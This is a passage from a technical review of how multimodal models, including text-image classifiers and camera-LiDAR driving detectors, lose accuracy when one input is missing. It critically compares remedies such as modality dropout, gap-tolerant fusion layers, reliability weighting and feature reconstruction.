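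The researchers compared these top directions in the jointly trained model with those in the same layer of the text-only model. If the columns of V₁ and V₂ hold the top *k* directions of the two layers, the principal angles between them are

θᵢ = arccos σᵢ(V₁ᵀV₂)

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. With one direction per layer, this is just the angle between two arrows. An average of 0° means that both layers respond to the same things, and 90° means that their top directions have nothing in common. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, one of the layers where text and image meet had turned by 16°, while the final classifier had turned by only about 2°.

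Across the 27 settings, the average angle in the layers where the modalities interact correlated with the total loss at r = 0.91, after rescaling within each family of models. Within the three larger families, the raw correlations were between 0.86 and 0.93.

This correlation is striking, but it doesn't establish that the turning causes the loss. The angle tracks the total loss, including the part due to missing information, so it doesn't isolate the part that training creates. The 27 points also come from only three datasets. SNLI-VE has about 350,000 training examples, roughly 40 times as many as Hateful Memes, and longer training could both turn the weights further and make the model more dependent on images, even if the turning itself did no harm. A large angle is not always harmful. In one of the fusion models, the layer that processes image features turned by 19°, more than the fusion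 layer, but it neither helps nor harms the result when there is no image.

To test whether the rotation causes the loss, the researchers partly reversed it. Their method, Geodesic Unlearning, rotates the top eight directions of one layer three-quarters of the way towards those of the text-only model and changes nothing else. It chooses the layer by combining the angle with a measure of how far the layer's output has shifted towards wrong answers. On SNLI-VE, this raised the cross-attention model's score without images from 66.4 to 74.4, recovering about half of what it had lost in training. The score with both inputs barely changed (86.6 to 86.5). This is a good result for a change to a single layer, and it is evidence that the rotation away from the text-only model harms the cross-attention model.

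The same edit raised BLIP-2's score by 0.01 points, although training had lowered it by 6.9 points on the same dataset. The researchers suggest that the dependence is spread over more layers in BLIP-2. That may be right, but it means the causal evidence comes mainly from fusion models.

One control experiment is also puzzling. Moving the same eight directions towards the same target gave a score of 66.8 along a straight line, compared with 74.4 along an arc. But three-quarters of the way along, the two paths differ by at most about 4° in any one direction, and for small angles they are almost identical. It is hard to see why such similar edits should produce results 7.6 points apart. The model may be extremely sensitive to this layer, or the two procedures may differ in some way other than the path.

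The method is awkward as a practical repair because it needs a text-only model as its target, and that model scores 81.9 without images, compared with 74.4 for the repaired model. Anyone who has trained the text-only model could switch to it when the images disappear, though the edit saves keeping two models on the machine. Retraining the original model with the image hidden in part of the training objective also did better than the edit. The retrained model scored 79.9 without images but lost about one point with both inputs. Retraining took 2,592 seconds, compared with 2,146 for the edit and its text-only target together.

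### From text and images to cameras and LiDAR

The three-way comparison can be made for driving too, because Xie and colleagues also tested versions of BEVFusion trained on one sensor. In the table below, the first two rows show mAP and the last two show F1.

| Setting | Both inputs | Trained on the remaining input only | Trained on both, one removed | Lost with the information | Created by training |
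|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, LiDAR removed except the wedge | 68.5 | 35.6 | 7.9 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| BEVFusion, cameras removed | 68.5 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Text and image, average of 27 settings, image removed | 76.7 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Text and image, cross-attention on SNLI-VE, image removed | 86.6 | 81.9 | 66.4 | 4.8 | 15.5 |

The three scores are in the same order in every row, so the basic finding carries over. The LiDAR row understates the part of the loss caused by training, because the jointly trained fusion model still had a wedge of LiDAR points and the camera-only model had none. The fusion model would have scored zero with every point removed.

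The size of the accuracy loss in text-image models does not carry over to detectors that use LiDAR. A text-image model that answers yes or no will be right about half the time on a balanced test even if it has learned nothing, which limits how far its score can fall. A detector has to place a box within a few metres of each object, and it can miss every object if the layers that place boxes depend on LiDAR features. A car that loses its LiDAR also loses much more useful information than a text-image model that loses an input. Sui and colleagues measured the principal angles only in text-image models, so whether BEVFusion's fusion layers turn in the same way is an open question.

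The loss due to missing information is an estimate that depends on how good the single-sensor model is. A better camera-only detector would make this unavoidable loss look smaller. The estimate also depends on which sensors remain. Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?*, trained separate models for different combinations of colour, event and depth data from real driving scenes. With all three, their best model scored 66.2 mIoU at segmentation. The model trained without depth scored 65.8, the one without event data 64.7, and the one without colour 57.7. Each model was tested with the same types of input it was trained on, so these drops don't include the loss that comes from a sensor disappearing after training. The depth data came from a pair of colour cameras, so we would expect a model with colour images to do well without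 it.

### How one sensor starves the others

The usual explanation for the part of the loss caused by training is that one sensor dominates. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a detector adds a score from the LiDAR branch to a score from the camera branch, then uses the logistic function to convert the sum into a probability that a car is present. If there is a car and both scores start at 0, the initial probability is 50%, so the error is 0.5. Training corrects each branch in proportion to this error.

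Suppose the LiDAR branch learns faster, because distances make cars easy to pick out. Once its score reaches 3, the probability is 95% and the error is about 0.05. Because the combined model is already accurate, the camera branch now gets a tenth of the correction it would get if trained alone, even though it has learned hardly anything. If the LiDAR is then removed, the probability drops back to about 50%.

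Real fusion networks mix features in more complicated ways than addition, but the driving results fit this account. Xie and colleagues suspect that LiDAR features gain disproportionate influence during training, which would explain why the detectors lose much less accuracy without cameras than without LiDAR. In the segmentation tests above, however, the dominant sensor was depth, and the models barely used the LiDAR.

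A weak camera branch only partly explains the loss of accuracy without LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues built a detector whose camera branch had learned to find objects on its own before it was combined with the LiDAR branch. When joint training sometimes left out the camera input but never the LiDAR input, the detector scored only 5.2 mAP without LiDAR. Apparently, either the layers after the camera branch had not learned to work from its features alone, or joint training had degraded those features.

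A network can also learn too little about a sensor because that sensor is rare in the training data. Montello and colleagues combined 16 public driving datasets, in which every sample has a colour image but only about a fifth have event data. If every measurement counts equally, colour images supply most of the corrections and the network learns little about the event camera. Weighting the modalities equally instead changed the results of a shortened training run by an amount within the noise.

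The choice of pretrained network made a larger difference. With a network that had learned only from ordinary images, adding event data lowered the segmentation score from 54.5 on colour images alone to 32.5, although both inputs were present in training and testing. Object detection with the same network improved. With a network that had learned to combine several kinds of input, adding event data raised the segmentation score slightly, from 62.6 to 63.3. So a fusion model can fail to use its sensors properly even when none is missing.

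The part of the loss caused by training can apparently be avoided, at least in some designs. Zhang and colleagues hid the LiDAR in a quarter of the training examples and the cameras in another quarter. Without LiDAR, their detector scored 32.8 mAP, almost the same as the 32.6 of their camera-only detector. It scored 68.3 with both sensors, so losing the LiDAR still lowered its score by 35.5 points.

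## Training a model to work without one of its sensors

Zhang and colleagues' detector almost matched a camera-only model after losing its LiDAR because one sensor or the other was regularly hidden during training. This technique, modality dropout, teaches the model to work with the remaining data without inferring anything about what is missing. Other methods with the same aim change the layers that combine the sensor data, or reduce the influence of a sensor whose data look unreliable.

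### How modality dropout works

*UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical way to train a detector that uses cameras and LiDAR. For each training example, the program hides one randomly chosen sensor with a probability of 50%, called the drop probability. If each sensor is equally likely to be chosen, the model trains on both sensors in half of the examples, on LiDAR alone in a quarter and on cameras alone in a quarter.

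Something then has to fill the place of the hidden data. The simplest filler is zeros, but zero can also be an ordinary value. In UniBEV, the features of both sensors average about zero, so one zero says nothing, although a whole grid of them does. Another option is a learned token, a set of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model and that stands in for the hidden sensor in every scene. Real data will almost never match the token, so the later layers can learn that it means "no data". A third option is to leave the input out altogether, which works only if the fusion layers accept a varying number of inputs. (*ModalPatch* (2026) instead fills the gap with features predicted from earlier frames, which makes it a form of reconstruction.)

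The stage at which training hides a sensor also matters. Wang and colleagues hide the bird's-eye-view features after the encoder has produced them. A camera that fails on the road may instead send black images, which an encoder can turn into features that aren't zero. A model trained this way therefore depends on other software to detect the failure and remove the camera's features. It can handle an announced loss but isn't prepared for an unnoticed one.

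The model then makes its prediction, and the program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is and that training tries to reduce. The target stays the same when a sensor is hidden: the model has to produce all the annotated boxes from the data it has left. Over many examples, training reduces

average loss = 0.5 × (loss with both) + 0.25 × (loss with LiDAR only) + 0.25 × (loss with cameras only)

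The last term helps the camera branch keep learning. In the simplified example from the previous section, the LiDAR branch learned quickly and cut the camera branch's correction from 0.5 to 0.05. With dropout, the camera branch still gets 0.05 in the half of the examples that have both sensors and nothing in the quarter where the camera is hidden, but it gets the full 0.5 in the quarter where the camera is the only sensor. The average correction is 0.15, three times as much as before.

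One side effect is that, in camera-only examples, the loss penalises the model for missing objects that are barely visible in any image. Some nuScenes boxes around such objects contain only a single LiDAR or radar point. The penalty may teach the model to guess.

Wang and colleagues kept the drop probability at 50% and varied how often each sensor was the one left:

| Share of training with LiDAR alone | Share with cameras alone | mAP, both sensors | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, cameras only |
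|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| 12.5% | 37.5% | 64.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 63.8 | 58.3 | 33.2 |
| 50% | 0% | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |

The camera-only score is 3.0 if training never shows the cameras alone and 33.2 if one example in eight does. Showing them alone more often adds less than three points. LiDAR-only examples matter less, since the LiDAR-only score is 45.5 even without them. Training with the cameras alone also improves the LiDAR-only score, which is lower in the last row than in the three rows above it even though the last row has the most LiDAR-only examples.

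These results suggest that a fairly low drop probability would be enough, but the experiment doesn't test that, because it kept the overall probability fixed. Other teams have used lower rates. *MambaFusion* hid sensors with a probability of 15%. Its detector has an NDS of 77.9 with both sensors, and keeps 87.9% of that without cameras (about 68) and 79.7% without LiDAR (about 62). Its mAP without LiDAR works out at about 50, which is high for a model that has only images. It is unclear how much of this is due to dropout, because the paper shows no version trained without it. The detector also processes eight frames at a time, which should help it estimate depth from images.

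### What it costs when every sensor works

With dropout, one set of weights must handle several sensor combinations, which might make the model worse at the normal one. To measure this, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaBEV*, took a model already trained on both sensors and continued its training with cameras alone, LiDAR alone and both, each a third of the time.

For object detection there was no cost. NDS with both sensors rose from 71.0 to 71.5, though the extra training may explain that. For mapping the road surface, mIoU fell from 70.4 to 68.5, and a longer second phase reduced the loss to 1.2 points. (The paper's main comparison lists the 70.4 alongside the map scores for missing sensors. Those come from the model after dropout training, whose own score with both sensors was 68.5.)

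In return, the map score without LiDAR rose by 17.9 points, from 36.5 to 54.4. If the LiDAR is missing for a fraction *p* of the time, the average map score improves only if *p* exceeds 1.9 / (1.9 + 17.9), or about 10%. No carmaker would accept a LiDAR that failed that often, so the training makes the map worse on average. The argument for it has to be that it improves the worst case. Without LiDAR, the same team's detector was close to blind before dropout training, with an mAP of 2.9, and reached 39.0 afterwards.

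A car could avoid this trade-off by using the original model while all its sensors work and switching to another when one fails. Hu, Qian and colleagues (2024) object in *t-READi* that switching is too slow and takes too much memory. In their tests, loading a 200 MB model took 160 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 108 km/h travels almost five metres. Keeping every model in memory avoids the delay but takes about 160 MB more for each one.

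The objection is reasonable for their main purpose, adapting a model to many levels of fog, snow, blur and bad exposure. It is weaker for missing sensors, because a car with cameras and LiDAR needs only three models. Together these take up about half a gigabyte, and the paper gives the memory of a Tesla Model 3 as 8 GB. The number of models does grow quickly with more kinds of sensor, since four kinds can be present in 15 combinations. Hu and colleagues also point out that the fast memory on the processor itself is far smaller.

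Their own system keeps one large model and swaps in small sets of replacement weights to suit the conditions, usually within 10 milliseconds. To handle missing sensors, it adds a second training objective to dropout. The program hides sensors with a probability of 10% and computes features for the scene both with and without the hidden data. A contrastive loss then trains the network to make the two sets of features more similar to each other than to the features of other scenes. Without the comparison to other scenes, the network could satisfy the objective by giving every scene identical features.

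This is close to reconstruction because it pushes the incomplete features towards the complete ones, but it adds nothing to the model that runs in the car. As the testers removed cameras, its mAP fell from 71 to 59, while the mAP of a model given zeros fell from 72 to 52. The comparison leaves out a model trained with plain dropout, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the contrastive loss and how much from hiding sensors.

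### Fusion layers that accept a gap

BEVFusion stacks camera and LiDAR grids, so when one sensor is missing, it needs a filler for that sensor's grid. Three designs avoid the need for a filler, each by changing a different part of the pipeline.

MetaBEV keeps BEVFusion's encoders but replaces the step that stacks the camera and LiDAR grids. It starts from a grid of learned queries, one for each patch of ground. Each query uses attention to sum relevant features from the camera grid, the LiDAR grid or both, so if the LiDAR is missing, its terms drop out. A small separate network for each sensor sets where to sample its grid and how much weight each feature gets. Further layers then exchange information between the queries.

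UniBEV also changes the stage before fusion. Wang and colleagues argue that BEVFusion's two grids are poorly aligned because it builds them from camera and LiDAR features in different ways. UniBEV builds both grids in the same way, using one set of queries to gather features from the images and, separately, from the LiDAR data. It does not estimate depth explicitly.

The model then takes a weighted average of the two grids. Each of the 256 feature channels has its own pair of learned weights that add up to 1. For example, a channel might take 70% of its value from LiDAR and 30% from the cameras. If the LiDAR fails, the cameras' weight becomes 100%, so the later layers still receive a grid of the usual size and roughly the usual magnitude. Summed over all channels, the weights are 149.9 for LiDAR and 106.1 for the cameras, which fits the evidence that detectors rely more on LiDAR.

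*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method. It widens BEVFusion's camera features to match the LiDAR features and averages the two instead of stacking them. When one sensor is missing, the fusion step passes the other sensor's grid on unchanged. Each training example appears three times, once with both sensors and once with each alone, and the same later layers handle all three cases. The encoders stay frozen throughout training.

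The table shows mAP for these designs, with dropout and without it:

| Detector | Tested by | Both sensors | Cameras removed | LiDAR removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, no dropout | Ge and colleagues | 68.5 | 61.8 | 0.5 |
| MetaBEV, no dropout | Ge and colleagues | 67.4 | 62.4 | 2.9 |
| MetaBEV, dropout | Ge and colleagues | 68.0 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| BEVFusion, dropout | Wang and colleagues | 58.7 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
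| MetaBEV, dropout | Wang and colleagues | 62.5 | 57.8 | 25.9 |
| UniBEV, dropout | Wang and colleagues | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| BEVFusion, no dropout | Essl and colleagues | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion, dropout | Essl and colleagues | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

Training matters far more than the fusion layers. If MetaBEV has never been trained with LiDAR missing, its flexible fusion is hardly better than BEVFusion with zeros in place of the LiDAR data. BEVFusion, despite its more rigid design, reaches 22.6 when trained with sensor dropout alone.

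Design still makes a difference once all the models have had dropout training. In Wang and colleagues' tests without LiDAR, UniBEV scores 12.4 points more than BEVFusion, which they credit to the better alignment of UniBEV's grids. That may be part of the reason, but changing how a model is trained can affect its score as much as changing its design. The same team's copy of MetaBEV scores 25.9, while MetaBEV's inventors reported 39.0. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild MetaBEV from the paper because its code wasn't public, and they trained every model without data augmentation (random changes to the training examples that usually improve accuracy).

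The rule for combining the two grids makes little difference. Wang and colleagues tested three rules in the same model, and the average mAP over the three sensor combinations was 51.9 for stacking with zeros, 52.3 for plain averaging and 52.5 for weighted averaging. Of the four rules Essl and colleagues tried, including cross-attention, the plain average kept the largest share of its clean NDS when the sensor data were corrupted, at 76.8%, with UniBEV 0.2 points behind.

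Without cameras, SB-BEVFusion's NDS drops only from 69.7 to 69.6, but without LiDAR it scores well below UniBEV. Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV's way of building the camera grid explains the gap. SB-BEVFusion's frozen encoders are another plausible cause. If joint training left the camera branch of the original BEVFusion undertrained, training the later layers can't correct that.

Comparing these models with single-sensor models shows how much of the avoidable loss, the part caused by training, remains. A UniBEV trained only on LiDAR scores 57.8, slightly less than the 58.2 that the dropout version scores without cameras. A UniBEV trained only on cameras scores 36.9, and the dropout version scores 35.0 without LiDAR. So dropout removes nearly all of this loss in UniBEV. It does less well in MetaBEV, at least for cameras. Ge and colleagues' camera-only version scores 49.4, 10.4 points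 more than the dropout version scores without LiDAR.

### Weighting each sensor by its reliability

These designs treat a sensor as either present or absent, but a camera facing a low sun still produces degraded images. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind the earlier finding that fusing a corrupted sensor can be worse than leaving it out. The task is panoptic segmentation, which gives every LiDAR point a class and separates individual objects, such as two parked cars. The score is panoptic quality (PQ), on a scale from 0 to 100.

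The researchers trained three existing fusion models and their own, UP-Fuse, with the same camera dropout. They then removed the cameras and compared the results with versions of the models that use only LiDAR:

| Model | LiDAR-only version | Both sensors | Cameras removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

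Without cameras, all four models score lower than their LiDAR-only versions. The gap is 4.2 to 5.0 points for the three existing models and only 1.2 for UP-Fuse. This gap is the part of the loss caused by training, and it remains here despite dropout.

Without cameras, UP-Fuse scores 7.0 points lower than it does with both sensors, and the others lose between 7.7 and 10.6 points. The 1.2 points therefore do not measure the full loss from missing cameras. The LiDAR-only version of IAL scores 3.3 points higher than UP-Fuse without cameras, so a car that switched to it when the cameras failed would do better than one that kept using UP-Fuse.

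UP-Fuse estimates how far damage to an image has distorted its features. During training, it makes a damaged copy of each image, for example by changing the brightness, shifting the colours or blacking it out. It passes the original and the copy through the same frozen encoder and measures the distance *d* between their features at each location. A small network learns to predict *d* from the damaged features alone, because on the road there is no clean original to compare with.

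The prediction becomes an uncertainty between 0 and 1:

U = 1 − e^(−d)

The model multiplies the camera features by 1 − U before it adds them to the LiDAR features. The camera features keep about 90% of their strength when *d* is 0.1 and 5% when *d* is 3. The weight varies across the scene, so glare in one corner of an image need not affect the rest.

In an ablation (a test that adds or removes one component at a time), the model scored 79.6 when trained without damaged images. Adding them lowered the score to 78.9, which is another measure of how much dropout hurts performance when all sensors work. Adding the uncertainty weights raised it to 80.7. The predicted distances correlate with the true ones at 0.96 for a blacked-out camera, the one case that a simple check would catch anyway, but only at 0.73 for fog and 0.64 for colour changes.

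In the most realistic test, which used real darkness, the researchers trained the models on 630 daytime scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. The three existing fusion models scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their LiDAR-only versions, while UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points above its own. The night scenes are a small sample and contain no buses, trailers, construction vehicles or traffic cones.

UP-Fuse also degraded less than IAL when the researchers rotated the cameras out of alignment, losing 4.4 points at 5 degrees while IAL lost 8.3. Mohan and colleagues credit the uncertainty weights, but it is hard to see how these could help much, because the damage in training affected colour and brightness, not geometry. A sharp, well-exposed image in the wrong place should produce normal features, and so should a frozen frame. The attention step, which samples several nearby points for each location,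 may have helped more.

The weighting also covers only camera failures, because UP-Fuse always uses the LiDAR features at full strength and needs LiDAR distances to place the camera features.

MambaFusion weights both sensors. For each cell of the bird's-eye-view grid, a small network looks at clues such as the density of LiDAR points, the spread of the depth estimates and the distance from the car, and outputs a number *g* between 0 and 1 that favours the cameras when it is high. Each sensor's branch also predicts a variance, σ². The cameras' share of the fused cell is then

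(g / σ_C²) / (g / σ_C² + (1 − g) / σ_L²)

where C stands for the cameras and L for LiDAR. If *g* is 0.5, this is the classical rule for combining two measurements. With standard deviations of 2 for the cameras and 1 for LiDAR, the cameras' share is 0.2, as in the earlier example with two distance sensors. If *g* falls to 0.1, the share drops to about 0.03.

The method only partly resembles the classical rule, in which the variances describe measured errors. MambaFusion's loss never compares its variances with real errors. One term keeps them from drifting far from 1, and otherwise training sets them to whatever values help detection, so they are better understood as learned weights than as estimates of error.

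On a benchmark with 20 kinds of simulated corruption, MambaFusion averages 68.5 mAP and BEVFusion 61.4. In snow, however, MambaFusion scores 65.2 and the rival RoboFusion 67.1, although MambaFusion is five points better on clean data. The paper attributes this to snow degrading both sensors at once, which makes sense because weighting can only shift influence from a bad sensor to a better one.

### Whether elaborate methods beat a simple one

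Each of these papers presents a new design and reports that it beats the older ones. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) tested whether such improvements hold up in a controlled comparison. The study reimplemented 19 published methods for combining modalities and ran them on nine datasets. Every method used the same encoders and had its own tuning budget, and no person appeared in both the training and test groups.

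Their baseline is deliberately simple. Each modality has its own encoder, whose output becomes one or more tokens, and a standard transformer processes all the tokens together. If a modality is missing, a mask makes the transformer skip its tokens. None of the 19 methods had more than about a 30% probability of beating this baseline by a meaningful margin, which the researchers set at one percentage point.

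Only a small part of the study concerns missing modalities. That part compares the baseline with three specialised methods on a single medical dataset of 10,345 samples that combine laboratory values, chest X-rays and heart recordings. All four methods performed similarly at every rate of missing data. One of the specialised methods generates the missing data with a diffusion model, and it took 203 seconds per training pass, compared with 14.6 for the baseline.

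This is good evidence that complicated methods need stronger proof than they usually get, but weak evidence about driving. Most of the nine datasets are medical or concern emotion and sentiment, and none involves driving or 3D detection. On the dataset used for the missing-modality test, the baseline scored about 0.65 with complete data, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so there was little room for any method to stand out. The study also found that combining modalities did not reliably beat using the best single one, whereas in driving a second sensor clearly helps.

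The baseline is also designed to tolerate missing sensors. It skips the tokens of a missing modality, which is close to what MetaBEV's attention does and to how SB-BEVFusion passes a single grid straight through. The driving results agree with the study of fusion rules, in which plain averaging does about as well as any other rule. They give less support to the idea that design never matters, because UniBEV and BEVFusion were still 12 points apart after the same dropout training.

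The criticism of research habits applies better to the driving papers. Of the papers that Rheude and colleagues surveyed, 11% used cross-validation, which repeats the test on different splits of the data, 21% showed error bars, and none tested for statistical significance. Among the driving papers, Wang and colleagues used the same validation scenes to choose their dropout proportions and to produce their main results, and their tables give single scores without error bars. A half-point lead of one fusion rule over another could easily be noise, but the rise from 2.9 to 39.0 that dropout gave MetaBEV is too large to be noise.

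## Reconstructing the missing sensor's data from the others

A reconstruction method fills in the missing sensor's data, whereas modality dropout trains the model to work without it. A small extra network estimates the missing data from the remaining sensors, and the rest of the model runs on the estimate as if every sensor were working. This avoids giving the later layers a kind of input that was absent from training, but they may weight the estimate as heavily as a real measurement.

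### What to rebuild, and from what

The most literal form of reconstruction recreates the raw data itself, meaning the image or point cloud. Wu and colleagues divide these methods into those that compose a substitute, using zeros or existing data such as an earlier frame, and those that generate new data with a trained network. The generators include generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step.

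Raw data is the right target if a person will look at the result, as a doctor looks at a scan. In a car, predicting raw data adds an unnecessary step. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *M-BEV* that a predicted image would have to go back through the encoder before the detector could use it, so they predict the encoder's features directly. The other driving methods in this section do the same.

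A model can also predict the complete final output directly, without reconstructing the missing sensor's data. Modality dropout does this for detection, and semantic scene completion does it for whole scenes.

A model can reconstruct a missing sensor's data from neighbouring sensors of the same kind, another modality or earlier frames. A neighbouring camera records the same moment, but overlaps the missing view only at its edges. Another modality may cover the whole view, but it measures something different. Earlier frames from the missing sensor also cover the whole view, but they become more out of date the longer the failure lasts.

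### How M²-Occ rebuilds a camera's features

M²-Occ, the occupancy method that Lin and colleagues published in March 2026, relies on neighbouring cameras. It adds two modules to SurroundOcc, a model that takes six camera images and labels a grid of 200 × 200 × 16 voxels covering 50 metres in each direction.

The method treats the six cameras as a ring, so each has a left and a right neighbour. If the front camera fails, the program crops a strip from the right edge of the front-left camera's features and places it at the left edge of the empty front view, because the two cameras' views overlap there. In the same way, it places a strip from the left edge of the front-right camera's features at the right edge of the front view. A learned mask token fills the space between the strips.

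The result is a rough draft of the missing features, with real data at the sides and a placeholder in the middle. The program adds numbers that encode each position in the view, then passes the draft through a decoder with six transformer blocks. The blocks let each position use information from all the others, so the decoder can extend the content of the side strips into the middle.

To train the decoder, the researchers hide cameras that were actually working, which means that the true features are available for comparison. The loss is the squared difference between the two:

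loss = (1 / number of hidden views) × sum over the hidden views of ‖rebuilt features − true features‖²

The views that were not hidden do not count towards this loss. If they did, the network could reduce it by copying its input.

The model then lifts the rebuilt features into the 3D volume along with the real ones. The second module, applied next, is a memory that holds a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class, such as "car" or "road". With each training batch, every prototype moves a tenth of the way towards the batch's average feature for its class. In use, the model adds the prototypes to each voxel's features in proportion to its own class probabilities. A voxel that it considers 60% car and 40% truck receives 0.6 of the car prototype and 0.4 of the truck prototype. This can sharpen a vague feature, but it also reinforces wrong estimates, because the weights come from the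 model's own probabilities.

Another version of the memory stores several prototypes per class, so that pickups and semi-trailers, for example, can have separate ones. It did worse than the simpler version. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because sparse evidence makes the choice among sub-prototypes unstable.

### The road comes back, and the small objects do not

There are two versions of the paper, with somewhat different results. These are the IoU scores in the revised one:

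| Cameras missing | SurroundOcc | SurroundOcc with M²-Occ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.18 | |
| One | 27.70 | 29.77 |
| Three | 20.00 | 26.20 |
| Five | 13.57 | 20.24 |

With one camera missing, the method recovers about 60% of the lost IoU. The gain grows from 2 points to almost 7 as more cameras go missing.

That pattern is odd for a method that borrows from neighbours. When only one camera in a ring of six still works, three of the missing views have no working neighbour, so the model has no strips of a live image to start from. It presumably fills those views with the typical layout of a street. The mIoU scores in the first version of the paper fit this explanation, because the model gets much better at detecting which space is occupied but hardly better, on average, at classifying what occupies it. With five cameras missing, IoU rises from 13.35 to 18.36 while mIoU goes from 4.99 to 5.04.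 With three missing, IoU rises by 5.5 points and mIoU by 0.2.

The results for single classes are more revealing. With the rear camera missing, the revised version has road IoU rising from 28.11 to 34.24, while pedestrian IoU falls from 8.68 to 5.96 and traffic-cone IoU from 7.40 to 5.47. The first version, whose models trained for 24 passes through the data instead of 6, shows the same pattern for the front camera:

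| Class | All cameras, SurroundOcc | Front missing, SurroundOcc | Front missing, with M²-Occ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 39.77 | 16.44 | 36.22 |
| Truck | 23.41 | 16.56 | 20.30 |
| Car | 31.48 | 26.90 | 26.89 |
| Pedestrian | 14.13 | 12.35 | 11.71 |
| Traffic cone | 11.15 | 10.20 | 7.18 |
| Bicycle | 11.65 | 10.37 | 5.36 |

The road score returns almost to its normal level, but the car score does not change. This is worrying for a planner, because the model now predicts a clear stretch of road ahead but is no better at finding the cars on it.

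Lin and colleagues blame the poor results for small objects on the narrow strips and on the loss of fine detail when a network generates features. The squared-error loss probably contributes too. As a simplified example, suppose a feature is 1 if a pedestrian stands at a certain spot and 0 otherwise, and a pedestrian is there in 5% of scenes with similar surroundings. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0.05, which is close to the value for an empty spot. If the road continues straight ahead in 90% of similar scenes, the best prediction for "road" is 0.9, which is close to the value for an observed road. The loss therefore favours common features over rare ones, such as a pedestrian at a given spot.

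This explains why small objects aren't recovered, but not why their scores fall below those of the unmodified model. SurroundOcc has no image of the sector straight ahead and presumably finds few bicycles there, so M²-Occ can't lose many correct detections in that sector, yet the bicycle score halves. Either the rebuilt features lead the model to mark bicycles that don't exist, or the modified model has become worse at finding bicycles in the five views that still work. The second explanation has some support, because the bicycle score is also lower with M²-Occ than without it (9.06 against 10.94) when the missing camera is the front-right one, whose loss has little effect on the model's overall score. The published scores cover the whole scene, so they don't show which explanation is right.

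The method is also slow. SurroundOcc takes 0.50 seconds per moment on a workstation graphics card. M²-Occ takes 0.77 seconds with one camera missing and 1.25 with five, because it rebuilds the views one after another. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly four metres in the extra 0.27 seconds that one missing camera adds. Memory use rises only from 5.9 to 6.1 GB.

### Whether the gain comes from reconstruction or from training

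Unlike plain SurroundOcc, M²-Occ has a reconstruction module and also hides cameras at random during training. Modality dropout alone can bring large gains when a whole sensor is missing, so hiding single cameras might well account for some of M²-Occ's improvement over SurroundOcc.

The paper's controls can't rule this out. Lin and colleagues tested the method with and without each module, but they did not report results for SurroundOcc trained with some cameras hidden and no reconstruction. Their baseline followed SurroundOcc's official implementation, which suggests that it was trained on complete views, though the description leaves this unclear.

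A test on a second occupancy model, TPVFormer, adds to the doubt. M²-Occ raised the pedestrian score there instead of lowering it, but it also raised the score when every camera was working and the reconstruction module had nothing to rebuild. At least part of the improvement must therefore come from the memory of prototypes or the change in training.

M-BEV, which introduced the border strips and mask token that M²-Occ uses, does include the missing control. Chen and colleagues attached their module to PETRv2, a camera-only detector, and measured the average mAP with one random camera missing. The plain detector scored 31.2. Further training with hidden cameras raised the score to 33.7, and adding reconstruction raised it to 35.0. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from the further training and one-third from reconstruction. Reconstruction without the further training scored 31.3,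 almost the same as the plain detector.

The paper's main result is a gain of 10.3 points with the rear camera missing, but the gain depends heavily on the detector. Without that camera, PETRv2 fell from 39.8 to 21.8, and M-BEV brought it back to 32.1. With another detector, BEVStereo, the gain in the same test was 2.1 points. PETRv2 apparently lost more than its rear view, since its average position error for the objects it still found rose from 0.75 to 1.02 metres, while BEVStereo's barely changed. Much of the 10.3-point gain may therefore come from correcting errors that PETRv2 made because the input was unfamiliar, and training can avoid that kind of error.

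M-BEV also recovers layout better than objects. In mapping the scene from above with one camera missing, it recovered 78% of the lost accuracy for lanes and 55% for drivable area, but only 33% for vehicles. In the paper's example images, it found vehicles near the edges of the missing view, which the strips cover, but struggled with small, distant objects in the middle. The best setting filled 76% of the missing view with the mask token.

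*SafeMap* (Hao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses more than the missing camera's two neighbours. It maps road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, which often continue from one camera's view into another's. The method lays the features of all the working cameras side by side in a panorama, with the missing camera's neighbours in the centre. A learned query that stands for the missing view then samples the panorama at points drawn from a bell curve, so most fall near the centre and a few fall on the more distant cameras.

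SafeMap's second component acts on the bird's-eye-view grid. Like Hu and colleagues' contrastive loss, it works only during training, when it pushes the grid computed with some cameras hidden towards the grid computed from all of them. This is a form of distillation, in which a model with less information is trained to imitate one with more.

Hao and colleagues started from the camera-only version of MapTR, which scores 50.3 mAP with six cameras and 39.9 on average with one missing. Adding either the reconstruction or the distillation alone raised the 39.9 to 46.5. Using both gave 47.3, so reconstructing the missing view added 0.8 points to a model that already had the distillation loss. A simpler reconstruction, which used a mask token and all the remaining views, added nothing on top of the distillation.

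| Method and score, one camera missing | Original model | Improved training, no view rebuilt | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-BEV on PETRv2, mAP | 31.2 | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| SafeMap on MapTR, mAP | 39.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
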